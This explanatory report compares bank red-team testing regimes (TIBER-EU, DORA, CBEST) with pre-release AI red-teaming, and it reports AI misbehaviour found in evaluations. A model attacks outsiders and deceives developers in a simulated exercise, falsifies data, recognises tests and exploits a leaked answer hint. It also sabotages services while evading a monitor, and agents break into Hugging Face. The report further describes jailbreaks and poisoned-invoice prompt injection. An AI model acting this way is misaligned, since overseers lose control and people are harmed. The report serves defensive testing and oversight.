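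Within three months of the supervisor's notice, the bank gives the test a code name and appoints someone to lead the control team, the small group of staff who manage the exercise. Apart from them, only the bank's board, the testers, the intelligence provider and the supervisor should know about the test. The European Commission explains that security staff who expect a test are likely to be more alert than usual, which would distort the result. Tests at US nuclear plants and airports have had the same problem.

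Within six months of the notice, the bank submits a scope document, which its board has to approve. The document lists all the bank's critical or important functions, such as payments, and explains why any of them will be left out of the test. It also names the computer systems behind each function and proposes "flags", the objectives that the red team will try to reach. A flag for payments might be to send €1 from a test customer's account to a stranger.

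The rules don't mention AI agents. The red team will attack the bank's AI agent only if the bank lists it among the systems behind a critical function and an attack scenario reaches it. If the test covers a supplier, such as the company whose model the agent runs on, the bank has to make sure the supplier takes part. If the supplier's participation could harm its other customers, several banks can arrange a pooled test instead.

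The bank hires an outside company to gather threat intelligence, and uses a red team of at least three people. The team's manager needs five years' experience and the other two need two years each. The most important euro area banks must hire external testers every time, while other firms can use their own staff for two tests out of three. The rules list the skills a red team should have, including exploit development, social engineering and physical break-ins, but not attacks on AI models. So a team could qualify even if nobody in it has ever tried a prompt injection. Sinha and colleagues describe a split between cyber and AI red teams, which makes this a realistic worry.

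The intelligence provider typically spends about four weeks finding out what an attacker could learn about the bank. Its report covers leaked passwords, vulnerable software, employees' posts online and information for sale on the dark web, and profiles the groups most likely to attack. The report must also include a scenario that threatens the availability of a service, one that threatens the accuracy of data and one that threatens confidentiality. The control team lead then chooses at least three scenarios from the provider's proposals. At most one of the chosen scenarios can depart from current intelligence, for example to try an attack that seems likely in future.

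This rule keeps the test realistic, but it bases most of the test on what attackers have done before. If criminals haven't yet used poisoned invoices against banks' AI agents, a bank can include that attack only in the single forward-looking place. If the bank uses that place for a different attack, it may wait three years for another chance to test this one.

The attack lasts at least 12 weeks, and the red team reports its progress weekly. If it gets stuck, the control team can give it a "leg-up", such as access to an internal network, so that it can spend the remaining time on later stages. Leg-ups are a sensible substitute for the extra months that a real attacker might have, or for an accomplice inside the bank. But a red team that reaches the payment system with a leg-up has shown that the inner defences are weak, not that the bank is easy to get into. The red team's report has to list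 every leg-up, so that readers can tell which defences it got through without help.

If the defenders notice the attack, the control team tries to stop the alarm from spreading and proposes a way to continue in secret. As a last resort, testers and defenders can finish the exercise together, and the time they spend on this counts towards the 12 weeks. Unlike real attackers, the testers must not deliberately interrupt a critical function, so even a sabotage scenario has to stop before it causes damage.

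Three full-time testers would put in 1,440 hours over 12 weeks, compared with 640 hours for the bank's own annual exercise. Even if they never succeeded, by the rule of three a fraudster with 600 hours could still have up to a 71% chance of success, assuming, as before, that success is equally likely in every hour. A clean result from the longer test would be better evidence of security than one from the annual exercise, but it would still be weak.

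After the attack, the control team lead tells the defenders that it took place. The red team has four weeks to write its report, and the defenders have ten weeks to write theirs, which lists the steps they detected. Within those ten weeks, the two sides replay the attack together. They also hold a joint exercise on the weaknesses it exposed, where they can try things that the red team couldn't test earlier. This may be the most useful part for the defenders, because they can compare each of the red team's actions with their own logs from the attack.

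The European Commission gives the bank eight weeks to submit a summary and a remediation plan after the supervisor has checked both reports. For each finding, the plan describes the root cause, the proposed repair, the people responsible, the expected completion date and the risk of doing nothing. The Commission sets no deadline for the repairs.

A bank that used all the time allowed would take about 60 weeks from the notice to the plan, not counting the supervisor's approvals. That is 26 weeks for the scope, 4 for intelligence, 12 for the attack, 10 for the reports and replay, and 8 for the plan. A fraudster who found a hole on the day the red team started could have 30 weeks to exploit it before the plan was due. The control team would probably learn of a serious hole sooner from the weekly reports, but an urgent repair might reveal the test to the defenders.

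### What the attestation confirms

At the end of the test, the supervisor gives the bank an attestation. Under DORA, it confirms that the bank carried out the test as required, so that other countries' authorities can accept the result instead of demanding their own test. The attestation lists the dates of the test, the functions it covered, the length of the attack and the documents the supervisor examined. It doesn't have to include whether the red team reached its flags, how serious the findings were or whether the bank has fixed any of the problems.

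Like the statement "We red-teamed the agent in March", the attestation therefore confirms that a test took place but doesn't certify that the bank is secure. A bank could get one even after its red team had reached every flag. This makes sense for mutual recognition, which needs only proof that the test was done properly. The European Central Bank also says that a TIBER-EU test doesn't end in a pass or a fail. A pass mark would give banks a reason to choose an easy scope and gentle testers.

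DORA also requires firms to run "appropriate tests" on critical systems at least once a year, between the red-team tests held every three years. Its examples include penetration tests and source code reviews, but also scans and questionnaires, which are much weaker than a red-team test.

One 12-week attack every three years takes as much time as three annual four-week attacks. In the earlier exposure model, perfect tests every three years left the agent exposed 83% of the time. Annual tests leave it exposed less of the time if each one finds more than about 68% of the attacks then open, so shorter, more frequent tests would probably suit the agent better. However, a 12-week test gives the red team time to move slowly through the whole bank and find out whether anyone notices, and four weeks may be too short for that.

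### What CBEST tests have found

Each year UK regulators publish a summary of CBEST results without naming the firms. The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025) covers 13 assessments of banks, insurers, asset managers and companies that run financial infrastructure. It reports 469 successful tactics, or about 36 per assessment.

A tactic can be any step in an attack, from collecting employees' email addresses to moving between computers, so 469 tactics don't amount to 469 break-ins. The report doesn't give the number of tactics that failed or how often the red teams reached their final targets, so readers can't calculate a success rate from it.

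Most of the weaknesses were ordinary. Staff kept passwords in spreadsheets and shared folders. Some systems lacked patches, the updates that close known holes. Poorly tuned monitoring missed the early stages of attacks, and some firms failed to notice data leaving the network. Many internal networks lacked segmentation, the barriers that stop an intruder moving from one part to another. Some firms lacked these barriers even between their development systems and those that serve customers. Some helpdesks made little or no effort to check who was contacting them.

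These weaknesses matter to a bank with an AI agent, even though none of them is specific to AI. A fraudster who finds an administrator's password in a spreadsheet might be able to raise the agent's payment limit, and then he wouldn't have to get past the filter.

The Bank of England's 2023 report and the Bank of England's 2024 report describe many of the same problems.

| Area | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
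|---|---|---|---|
| Passwords and access | Poor password hygiene; critical servers without multi-factor login | Weak or plain-text passwords; administrator logins without multi-factor login | Weak or plain-text passwords; excessive access rights |
| Configuration and patches | Insecure or untested configuration | Inconsistent configuration; missing patches | Inconsistent configuration; missing patches |
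| Segmentation | Poorly separated networks | "Flat" networks; development and live systems not separated | Critical systems not separated; development and live systems not separated |
| Monitoring | Missing logs, or logs not kept long enough | Poorly tuned detection; data theft missed | Poorly tuned detection; data theft missed |
| Staff | Sensitive details in job adverts and on social media | The same, plus phishing | The same, plus phishing and weak helpdesk checks |

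The 2023 report already called network weaknesses a recurring issue. The 2023 and 2024 reports list missing multi-factor login, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password, as a common gap. The 2025 report doesn't include it among the exploited weaknesses, although the regulators still recommend multi-factor login. In 2024 the regulators also found that some firms couldn't contain the red team after detecting it, and that others coordinated their response over channels an intruder might be able to read.

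The 2023 report also lists successes. Some passwords resisted cracking, and some defenders removed the intruders before they could affect an important service. Firms with securely configured basic systems disrupted the simpler attacks by less skilled opponents. The later reports have no comparable list, so readers can't tell whether good practice has become more common.

Firms in CBEST also rate their own threat intelligence. In 2023 and 2024, they gave low scores to planning and to the daily work of producing intelligence. In 2025, the daily work was the strongest area for most firms, and scores in every area exceeded their targets. The red teams still found that some firms monitored their networks badly. The two results don't contradict each other, because gathering intelligence and spotting intruders are different jobs, and different firms took part. But a bank's board should give more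 weight to the red team's findings, because they aren't the firms' ratings of themselves.

### Why the same weaknesses recur

The annual reports can't show that firms fail to repair what the tests find, because each report covers only the firms in the latest cycle. A firm that took part in 2023 may have repaired everything and not had another test since.

Recurring weaknesses are better evidence that firms learn too little from one another's tests. The regulators publish the findings so that other firms can check for the same weaknesses. Firms in the 2025 cycle could read the 2023 report, and probably the 2024 one, before their own tests. Red teams still found passwords stored in plain text at some of these firms.

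The same weakness can also reappear in red-team reports after a firm has made progress on it. Suppose a firm with 50,000 accounts cuts the number with easily guessed passwords from 50 to 5. A red team needs only one weak password, so its next report will probably mention weak passwords again. The time the red team took to find one would be more informative. If it rose from an hour to two weeks, the regulators would know that the firm had made progress.

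New weaknesses also appear as staff join, engineers set up servers and software ages. The Bank of England says good cyber hygiene takes continuous effort, and warns that quick fixes often leave the underlying cause in place. If a firm changes a password found in a shared folder but has no rule against storing passwords there, the next red team will find another.

The regulators could distinguish between these explanations by following the same firms through successive tests. They could publish the share of old findings that reappear and the change in how long testers take to first succeed, still without naming the firms. They may already track this privately.

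It is harder to find out whether the tests prevent real breaches. None of the three CBEST reports compares breaches at tested and untested firms. Such a comparison could easily mislead, because the regulators choose systemically important firms, which probably attract more capable attackers and spend more on security. It would also need a lot of data. Suppose 2% of untested banks suffer a serious breach each year and testing halves the rate. A study would need about 2,300 bank-years in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, which would take 23 years with 100 banks in each group.

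Malicious acts caused a relatively small share of euro zone banks' major cyber incidents from the start of 2025 to September 2026, and most of those malicious incidents had little impact, according to ECB findings reported in CNA's *Outsourcing is a bigger risk than scams for euro zone banks* (2026). About a fifth of incidents began at outside suppliers. Testing may have helped limit the damage, but it is also possible that few capable attackers have tried hard.

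Walker (2026) reports in *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks* that the ECB's latest annual review found deficiencies at 92% of lenders and gave nearly three-quarters poor scores. This was a general supervisory review, not a red-team test, so the figures don't measure how easily an attacker could get in. They do suggest that supervisors would expect a red team to find weaknesses at most banks.

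### How strong is the assurance?

The foreword to the 2025 report says that CBEST continues to deliver "strong assurance". Later, the report tells firms to check that their repairs work rather than assume they have reduced the risk.

These statements conflict if "strong assurance" means confidence that the tested firms are secure, because the 469 successful tactics are much better evidence that the firms aren't. The statements are compatible if it means that, after a realistic test, regulators can be confident that they know about some of a firm's important weaknesses and that the firm has a plan to deal with them. The Bank of England doesn't say which meaning it intends, or what amount of effort or period the assurance covers.

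The Bank recommends that firms decide early how they will measure whether they have fixed a weakness, and that risk managers and internal auditors oversee the work. DORA requires firms to have internal methods for confirming that they have fully dealt with each weakness. But neither the Bank's report nor DORA requires the original red team to come back and try again. A few days of retesting, in which the team could vary its attack, would give a bank's board much better evidence that the weaknesses are fixed than a list of completed repairs.

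The Bank strongly encourages firms to hire a different red team for each CBEST, and says that regulators will question those that don't. Changing teams makes a firm less reliant on one team's habits and tools, but it also makes results harder to compare. If the new team finds less than the old one did, the firm may have improved or the new team may be worse. A bank could make comparison easier by asking the new team to repeat the old team's successful attacks before trying its own.

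### The response to AI-assisted attacks

In June 2026 the European Systemic Risk Board (2026), which monitors risks to the EU's financial system, issued a formal warning about AI models that are good at cyber attacks. The Board says these models can turn a software flaw into a working exploit in minutes or hours, a task that used to take human experts days or weeks. It doesn't give measurements for these times, although AISI's tests also show rapid improvement in AI models' cyber skills.

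Banks may have too many patches to install as well as too little time. They normally test a patch before installing it, because a faulty one can cause an outage. Suppose a bank can test and install 40 critical patches a month, and its suppliers start to release 60. The backlog would grow by 20 a month, so the bank would have to either leave holes open or test patches less carefully. The European Systemic Risk Board expects AI to help defenders too, but expects attackers to benefit more in the short to medium term.

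Faster exploit development affects some TLPT results more than others. If the red team found no unpatched server in March, that finding loses much of its value when somebody discovers the next serious flaw. A finding that the bank takes nine days to install an urgent patch should stay useful longer, because it describes the bank's staff and procedures. But a nine-day delay that may have been acceptable when exploits took weeks to write isn't acceptable if they take an hour.

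The chair of the ECB's supervisory board wrote to the chief executives of the most important euro area banks on 7 July. The letter, *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (Buch, 2026), asked each bank for an action plan by 31 October. The short-term priorities were faster patching, better monitoring and checks on suppliers, starting with systems exposed to the internet. The ECB also told banks to assume that attackers would get through their outer defences.

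The letter told banks to promptly address weaknesses found in earlier inspections and a 2024 stress test. Evidently, some banks had left known weaknesses unrepaired for a year or more. To free staff for the work, the ECB postponed its annual questionnaire on IT risk from September 2026 to February 2027. Buch also promised to compare the plans and share the conclusions with the banks, but she didn't ask for more frequent TLPT.

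The strongest official criticism of scheduled checks is in *Toward a consistent and risk-based approach for ICT risks* (2026), a statement of 31 July from the European Supervisory Authorities, the EU's banking, insurance and markets authorities. They envisage a move from periodic to continuous monitoring. They warn that AI-driven attacks can learn from failed attempts and quickly change tactics, which makes the gaps between scheduled checks "highly exploitable". Annual penetration tests may therefore be insufficient. This describes an adaptive adversary, and the criticism would apply more strongly to a test every three years.

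The European Supervisory Authorities also recommend periodic resilience testing with AI-assisted attack scenarios. The two recommendations are compatible because software can scan a network every hour, but a team of people can't run a 12-week attack every month. Both recommendations are only examples in an annex, which says that it adds no requirements.

The warning, the letter and the statement all leave the three-year interval and the 12-week minimum unchanged. The European Systemic Risk Board says only that it will consider whether testing frameworks should reflect the new risks. Supervisors could act sooner, because DORA already allows them to ask an individual bank for more frequent tests. They could also ask for the forward-looking scenario in the bank's next TLPT to be an AI-assisted attack, because their test managers have a say in choosing the scenario.

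By October, UK and euro area supervisors were pressing banks to improve their plans for recovering from an attack, according to *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in Khaleej Times. UK supervisors encouraged the largest banks to consider recovery systems entirely separate from their main technology. They intended to work with the industry instead of adding requirements. The report relies on unnamed sources, and the Bank of England declined to comment.

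The euro area banks have since sent in their action plans, according to newmoney's *Τράπεζες*, an article in the Greek business press. It summarises one of the demands as being that banks search for weaknesses more often, because a periodic check isn't enough. It adds that a Cypriot bank came under attack for 200 hours in the third quarter of 2026. An attack of that length, a little over eight days, could begin and end between two monthly tests. The security company CrowdStrike said in October that a person in China had probably used AI tools to hack South Korean banks, Khaleej Times reports.

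US regulators have been asking what stops banks' own AI agents from exceeding their authority, whether people still make the key decisions and how staff can shut the agents down. A red team could test some of this by trying to make the customer-service agent exceed its payment limit and then timing how long the bank takes to switch it off.

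## How do these exercises compare with testing an AI model once before release?

A bank's TLPT targets systems that customers already use. The developer of the model inside the bank's AI agent also runs red-team tests, but does much of this work before release. OpenAI, for example, tested GPT-6 Astra before releasing it on 3 September 2026. The model's system card (a developer's public report on a model's abilities and risks) covers tests by OpenAI's staff and several outside organisations. OpenAI had a strong reason to test thoroughly because it rates Astra "Critical" for cyber security, a level that none of its earlier models had reached. OpenAI believes that, with the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step.

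### The tests before Astra's release

The card describes many tests. The table covers those most relevant to Astra's safeguards and to how the model behaves when nobody is trying to misuse it.

| Tester | What it had | What it tried | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four private firms | Model with safeguards; feedback on which layer blocked an attempt | New jailbreaks | None serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria |
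| OpenAI's automated attackers | Model with safeguards; its private reasoning and the safeguards' rules | Old, altered and new jailbreaks | Some new ones that gave help with exploits |
| SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit | Model with safeguards | Biology requests that the model should refuse | 82.9% refused (GPT-5.6 Sol: 66.2%) |
| Gray Swan | Model with safeguards | 1,810 known prompt injections | 8.5% chance of success within 15 attempts (Sol: 27%) |
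| AISI | Model in a simulated network | Hard cyber exercises with the internet apparently left open | Attacks on outsiders in 60 of 499 runs |
| Apollo Research, which tests models for deception | Near-final model, for three days | Six settings designed to reveal deception or sabotage | In one task, false data in 17 of 10,000 runs |

OpenAI judged each jailbreak from the four private firms first on how much forbidden help it obtained, then on how much of the model's skill survived, since a jailbreak that makes the model incompetent is less dangerous. No attack met both criteria, though the firms may have found weaker jailbreaks. OpenAI doesn't name the firms or say how many attempts they made or how many hours they worked, so outsiders can't use the rule of three to put an upper limit on the success rate.

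OpenAI's own automated search did find new jailbreaks that made the model help develop exploits. The search had an advantage over any outsider because it could use the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering) and the safeguards' internal rules. One measured part of the search used about 200,000 GPU hours just to run the model under attack. The card doesn't say whether these jailbreaks would have met the criteria applied to the private firms, or whether the firms tested before or after OpenAI dealt with them. But a customer who heard only about the firms' clean result would have got too favourable an impression.

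Gray Swan's test was static, because the 1,810 injections came from its contests earlier in the year. An attacker who adapted to Astra would probably succeed more than 8.5% of the time. SecureBio's figure came with a drawback, since the share of harmless biology requests that got through fell from 99% for Sol to 95.3% for Astra.

AISI tested Astra as a possible attacker. It gave the model difficult hacking exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and somebody seemed to have left internet access on by mistake. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra went beyond the exercise and attacked outsiders. In some runs it wrote malicious code for an open-source project or invented identities to deceive the project's developers. Other language models simulated all the tools, so the attacks harmed no real project. When AISI stated more explicitly that the internet was out of bounds, Astra attacked outsiders in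 2 of 500 runs. Its reasoning often mentioned that the network might be simulated, and AISI doesn't yet know how much difference this made.

Apollo needed a large sample to measure how rarely Astra falsified data. GPT-5.6 Sol had falsified data in 36 of 100 runs, but if Astra's true rate were 0.17%, 100 runs would have had an 84% chance of producing no false data. Apollo puts little weight on the low rate because it had only three days and Astra's reasoning frequently mentioned that it was being tested.

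OpenAI made several changes before releasing Astra. It added measures against the jailbreaks that its automated search had found. It also began monitoring customers' use with a system it already used internally, which reads the model's reasoning and actions and can stop a task. Astra refuses a wider range of cyber requests from accounts that OpenAI considers high-risk. Only a small group of testers initially got its advanced cyber functions. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release over several weeks while it did this work. Some of the changes came not from testing Astra but from an incident in July, when other OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber test.

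Some outside testers had earlier versions of the model, so their results apply to the released model only if the final changes made no important difference. OpenAI calls the version Apollo tested near-final and representative, which is reassuring but hard for an outsider to check.

Nineteen days later, Anthropic similarly reported in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 that it had found no evidence of a "critical-severity" jailbreak. Like OpenAI's statement about the four firms, this does not rule out less severe jailbreaks. When Anthropic tested the model as an agent without its production safeguards, the model refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models compared. Anthropic released it with the safeguards on and with a temporarily wider margin against jailbreaks. This can be a sensible decision, but security then depends on the safeguards around the model, which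 a later update could weaken.

### Comparing Astra's tests with a bank's

| | Bank TLPT under EU rules | Tests before Astra's release |
|---|---|---|
| Object tested | Critical functions, including staff and ordinary software | A model and its developer's safeguards |
| Live system | Yes | No |
| Source of scenarios | Outside intelligence on likely attackers | OpenAI's threat scenarios and policies; outside testers' own tests |
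| Do the defenders know? | Only a small group | The developer knows, and the model may recognise a test |
| Duration | At least 12 weeks of attack | Three days for Apollo; unpublished for the four firms |
| Repetition | At least every three years by default | With each new model |
| Duty to repair | A remediation plan, with no fixed deadline | OpenAI's own policy |
| Supervisor's role | Oversees the test and attests that it took place | OpenAI's leadership decides, with advice from an internal group |
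| Publication | No public report on each bank | A public system card |

A test of Astra alone can't show that a bank keeps the administrator's password in a spreadsheet, that its fraud team ignores alerts at weekends, or what happens when the model gets access to the bank's payment function. OpenAI tested realistic workplace software before release, but no developer can reproduce every customer's permissions, data and staff.

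OpenAI partly makes up for the lack of live use by replaying 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given to earlier models. It kept each conversation up to the last step and had Astra produce that step with simulated tools. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 tasks, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks. As a check on realism, another model had to pick the real record from a pair, and it wrongly chose Astra's simulated one 42.6% of the time. If the two were indistinguishable, it would be wrong half the time. Replaying tasks is a good way to predict how the model will behave for OpenAI's employees, but OpenAI warns that it is less informative about outside customers. The conversations also didn't include attacks on the model, such as a poisoned invoice.

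### A model that may recognise the test

Banks keep a TLPT secret from their security staff so that the staff behave normally. An AI developer also has to worry that the model itself will behave differently if it suspects a test. In the replayed tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a possible test 9.6% of the time, compared with 2.8% for Sol. In Apollo's more artificial settings, Astra's rate was 41% at one level of reasoning effort and 51% at the highest.

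A test can also contain accidental clues. In one of OpenAI's biology tests, the model had to find the one protein in each set of five that binds to a target. The instructions didn't reveal that there was only one, but the name of a software setting contained the words "single_true". Some intermediate versions of the model used this to work out the answer, much as airport screeners had learned to recognise the test bag. OpenAI has since retired the test.

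None of this proves that Astra behaves well only when it recognises a test. When OpenAI looked only at replayed tasks where neither model's reasoning mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. But this check misses cases where a model recognises a test without writing that down, and Astra can control its written reasoning much better than earlier models could. When told to follow a rule about how it reasons, such as avoiding certain words, Astra succeeded in 60.9% of medium-length examples, compared with 16.1% for Sol. Reasoning that doesn't mention a test is therefore weaker evidence of not recognising one for Astra than it was for Sol.

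The bank has some advantage here because its red team can test the live agent during its normal work. A prompt injection in a real invoice, sent from a test customer's account, looks like the agent's other tasks. The red team still has to avoid patterns that reveal the test, such as always using the same invented supplier.

### Independence and supervision

OpenAI selects its outside testers, sets the criteria for a serious jailbreak, decides whether to release the model and writes the public summary. It says it has longstanding relationships with the four private firms. Long-term testers know where to look, but they may also develop blind spots or hesitate to upset a regular client.

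A bank also chooses and pays its red team, but under detailed rules. *Comparing the TIBER-EU Framework with Other Established Non-EU TLPT Frameworks*, a June 2026 guide from Malta's financial supervisor (MFSA), describes them. External testers need five references from earlier penetration or red-team tests, the intelligence provider needs three, and both need insurance against misconduct and negligence. A company that supplies both services must keep the two groups of staff separate. The intelligence staff can't help defend the bank during the test.

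These requirements don't guarantee a good test, and they make testers harder to find. According to the MFSA, many firms in the EU's industry consultation thought the rules too strict for the number of providers available. The MFSA also cites a May 2026 Bank of Italy paper on the shortage of skilled people. In response, the MFSA lets testers cite experience from similar schemes elsewhere. It considers the British and Canadian schemes closest to the EU's, partly because regulators lead them. Hong Kong's and Singapore's schemes use threat intelligence too, but they aren't led by regulators in the same way.

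AI developers publish more about their tests than banks do. Anyone can read how often Astra's safeguards failed in SecureBio's test, whereas a bank's customers will never see its TLPT report. OpenAI leaves out details that would help attackers and keeps a fuller internal report, but outsiders can still criticise its methods, even if they can't repeat them. In banking, the supervisor sees much more than the public and can question the bank in private. A careful regime would give the full evidence to someone independent and publish a summary for everyone else.

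### What carries over from banking

The company that deploys a model can adopt live testing most easily. A bank whose AI agent runs on an OpenAI model, for example, can include the agent in a threat-led penetration test (TLPT). The bank doesn't need OpenAI's permission to test whether its own payment limit works, but it should agree the test with OpenAI if the attack will touch OpenAI's systems.

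Threat intelligence carries over too, and developers have material that banks lack. OpenAI tests its misuse monitors partly on conversations from the team that investigates abuse of its products. OpenAI's cyber scenarios include a large intrusion into the international financial system. A bank could ask its AI supplier which attacks on payment agents it has seen, and pass the answer to its threat intelligence provider.

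Bank red teams also test whether anybody notices an attack, and AI developers have begun to do something similar before release. OpenAI instructed Astra to do ordinary coding work while secretly sabotaging reconstructed copies of the company's services, for example by turning off monitoring. A specialised monitor that saw everything the model did caught almost all of the successful sabotage. OpenAI's production system did less well. It pages the security team only for the problems it ranks as most urgent, and Astra sometimes avoided that rank. For a bank, an alert that nobody reads over a weekend may be nearly as bad as no alert, so its red team should record when somebody acts as well as when the software detects the attack.

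AI testing is in some ways ahead of banking at checking that fixes work. Banking rules don't require a retest, while OpenAI tests each new model against known jailbreaks and systematic variations of them. In OpenAI's benchmark, none of the old cyber jailbreaks or their variations produced a successful exploit on Astra. A jailbreak is mostly text, so replaying it takes much less effort than breaking into a bank's building a second time. Banks could use the same method for the part of a threat-led penetration test (TLPT) that targets the AI agent.

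### Weaknesses without a patch

The remediation plan after a TLPT lists a repair and an expected completion date for each weakness. This works for an unpatched server, but prompt injection may never be completely fixable.

Cyber security has a few problems of this kind. Sinha and colleagues mention Spectre, a class of flaws in modern processors, and the Border Gateway Protocol, an insecure system for routing internet traffic that is too widely used to replace. Engineers patch against individual attacks where they can, make attacks harder to carry out, and add further layers of defence. Sinha and colleagues recommend the same for AI. They also think AI has an advantage, because companies aren't yet locked into insecure designs and can still choose ones that don't rely on a perfectly secure model.

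For the agent's weakness to poisoned invoices, a bank's remediation plan could therefore record a £50 payment limit, the remaining risk that the board accepts, and a date for the next attempt to get past the filter. Leaving the "completed on" box empty would be more accurate than entering the date when somebody blocked the three invoices in the red team's report, because other poisoned invoices might still get through.

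### One model, many agents

One model can serve thousands of companies, so testing it before release can benefit all of them. If the developer corrects a weakness in its filters, every customer who uses those filters gets the fix, perhaps within hours.

Attackers also benefit from sharing attacks. Suppose a prompt injection takes 600 hours to develop and works, with small changes, on the agents of 100 banks that use the same model. The attackers have then spent six hours per bank, so each bank that assumed a fraudster would need 600 hours to attack it has overestimated the effort by a factor of 100.

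The customers' agents differ, too, in ways that affect security. In OpenAI's workplace tests, which used ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, Astra made unauthorised transactions at a rate of 6.8%. With written instructions on when to ask the user for approval, the rate fell to 4.3%. The same instructions cut Sol's rate from 38% to 7.4%. OpenAI includes them by default for users, but a bank writes its own system prompt. If it leaves the instructions out or contradicts them, it can't rely on the lower figures. (These were scenarios with an easy mistake to make, not attacks, so a fraudster might achieve more.)

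Protection can also depend on how a bank connects to the model. OpenAI's monitor for misaligned behaviour doesn't cover use of Astra through one of the company's programming interfaces. Through another, some types of request can trigger an alert but not an automatic pause. A bank that reads about the monitor in the system card should check whether the monitor covers its own connection.

The pooled tests that EU rules allow would suit a popular model well. The developer could provide the kind of access that Astra's private testers had, and the banks could provide realistic payment functions and invoices. Each bank would still have to test its own permissions and its staff's response.

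### Weights that nobody can recall

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Sinha and colleagues note that attackers then have full access to the model, and that the developer can't repair weaknesses after release. An update protects only people who choose to install it, and a criminal will keep the old version.

Once a model's weights are public, the developer can't take them back, so the test before release is the last one that can prevent misuse of the model itself. The developer should run that test without any safeguard that a user could remove, and allow for attack methods to improve for years. Later tests can still inform public warnings and the next release.

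A bank that runs its payment agent on an open-weight model is in a much better position than the developer because it controls its own copy and can add a filter, replace the model or switch off the payment function. A supplier also can't update the model without the bank knowing. But fraudsters can practise on an identical model, so the bank should assume in its periodic tests that they already have. It should also put its limits in separate software that fraudsters can't download and study.

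### Should AI red teams join cyber red teams?

In September 2025, Sinha and colleagues argued that AI red-teaming should develop as a specialised branch of cyber red-teaming instead of a separate field. Cyber red teams have already adapted to the internet, cloud services and connected household devices. Before a test, they write rules of engagement that set out its scope, limits and legal protection. They study particular groups of attackers and have procedures for coordinated disclosure, in which the finder of a flaw and the affected companies agree who to tell, when to repair it and when to publish.

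AI teams could learn from these exercises. Sinha and colleagues describe an attack that extracts a model's training data. Researchers told OpenAI, which patched the weakness, but Google later released models that also had it. Better coordination might have prevented that. Sinha and colleagues also criticise AI red teams for ignoring easier routes to the same harm. A jailbreak that produces dangerous instructions matters less if the attacker could find them with a web search.

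Some people prefer to keep AI testing separate from cyber security, with separate disclosure centres and bug bounties for AI. They argue that cyber security would impose the wrong structure on AI testing while it is still changing fast. Sinha and colleagues respond that attackers ignore the boundary between the two fields.

This answer is convincing for the bank's AI agent. A fraudster might use a leaked password to get into a supplier's email account, send a poisoned invoice from it, and rely on an overly broad permission to get the payment through. One team that could try the whole sequence would learn more than two teams with separate reports. The TLPT rules make it harder to form such a team, because an AI specialist may not have the required penetration testing experience. The bank's red team could presumably meet the minimum with three conventional testers and add an AI specialist as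 a fourth member.

The argument is weaker for testing a model before release. A cyber red team usually needs to find only one path to its objective. Apollo needed 10,000 runs to measure a rate of 0.17%, which is closer to laboratory work than to finding a way in. SecureBio's assessment required people who could judge whether an answer about biology was dangerous. Sinha and colleagues accept that red teams would need chemists, virologists and psychologists for some tests. Cyber security would then supply the procedures, but most of the expertise would come from other fields.

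Sinha and colleagues also wrote that misaligned systems, which act against their developers' intentions, seemed to pose very little risk at the time. That judgement looks worse now, because ten months later OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. But the paper's comparison of a misaligned model to an insider threat, an employee who already has access and misuses it, is still a good guide to dealing with such systems. Banks have long experience with insiders, and their usual controls, such as narrow permissions and a second person's approval for large payments, work whether or not a fraudster has tricked the agent.

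The argument has not been tested directly. The evidence that the two fields work separately comes from a review of published papers, and commercial teams may combine skills without publishing about it. A supervisor could arrange a fairer comparison by giving several mixed teams and several pairs of separate teams the same copy of a bank's agent, budget and objective, and counting how many of each achieved the objective.

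### What a test before release does better

A developer can respond to a bad result by not releasing the model. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it has held back models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. It now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before customers get it. A bank has no equivalent option after a TLPT, however bad the findings, because it is already open and its customers still need their money during the repairs.

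Testers can also try things before release that would be reckless on a live system. A TLPT must stop before it interrupts a critical function, but AISI could let Astra attack open-source projects because the projects weren't real. SecureBio tested a version without the training to refuse dangerous requests, which shows what an attacker might gain if every safeguard failed. Before release, testers can also repeat the same task thousands of times on an old and a new model, which makes it much easier to tell whether the new one is safer.

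A decision to hold back a model is only as sound as the standard used to make it. OpenAI sets its own standard and has a commercial interest in releasing. The delays to Astra and GPT-6.1 are evidence that it sometimes postpones a release despite that interest, but they don't show how many other models it should have delayed. An outside body that saw the full evidence could judge this better than readers of a system card.

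The bank could apply this idea to its agent by requiring a red-team test before the agent can pay new recipients. The function would stay switched off until the team had failed to break it within an agreed budget. The bank could then release it to 1,000 customers with a £50 limit before offering it to everyone. The test would still be a one-off, but a bad result would delay the launch rather than lose customers their savings.

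### What has to happen again after release

The system being tested changes quickly after release. Within 26 days of Astra's launch, OpenAI had added to the system card two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and a new line of always-on agents built on Astra. Fifteen days after adding the smaller models, it published *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a report on an update to them, with sections on jailbreaks and prompt injection. By 17 November, 75 days after Astra's release, Gray Swan had a report on GPT-6.2 Astra. At that pace, a supplier would replace its model more than 14 times between two TLPTs.

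Laws and voluntary schemes differ in whether they call for red-teaming, audits or reporting. Red-teaming requires somebody to attack the system. An audit checks whether a company has followed its rules or procedures, and a reporting duty requires the company to tell others what it did. A company could pass an audit and publish a report even though nobody had attacked the current version of its system.

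Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, to conduct and document adversarial testing, or red-teaming, but it doesn't set how often. The EU's voluntary code of practice for these models, published in July 2025, partly addresses this with regular reporting. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires developers of the most advanced models to publish reports that include the results of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It doesn't require red-teaming or an independent audit.

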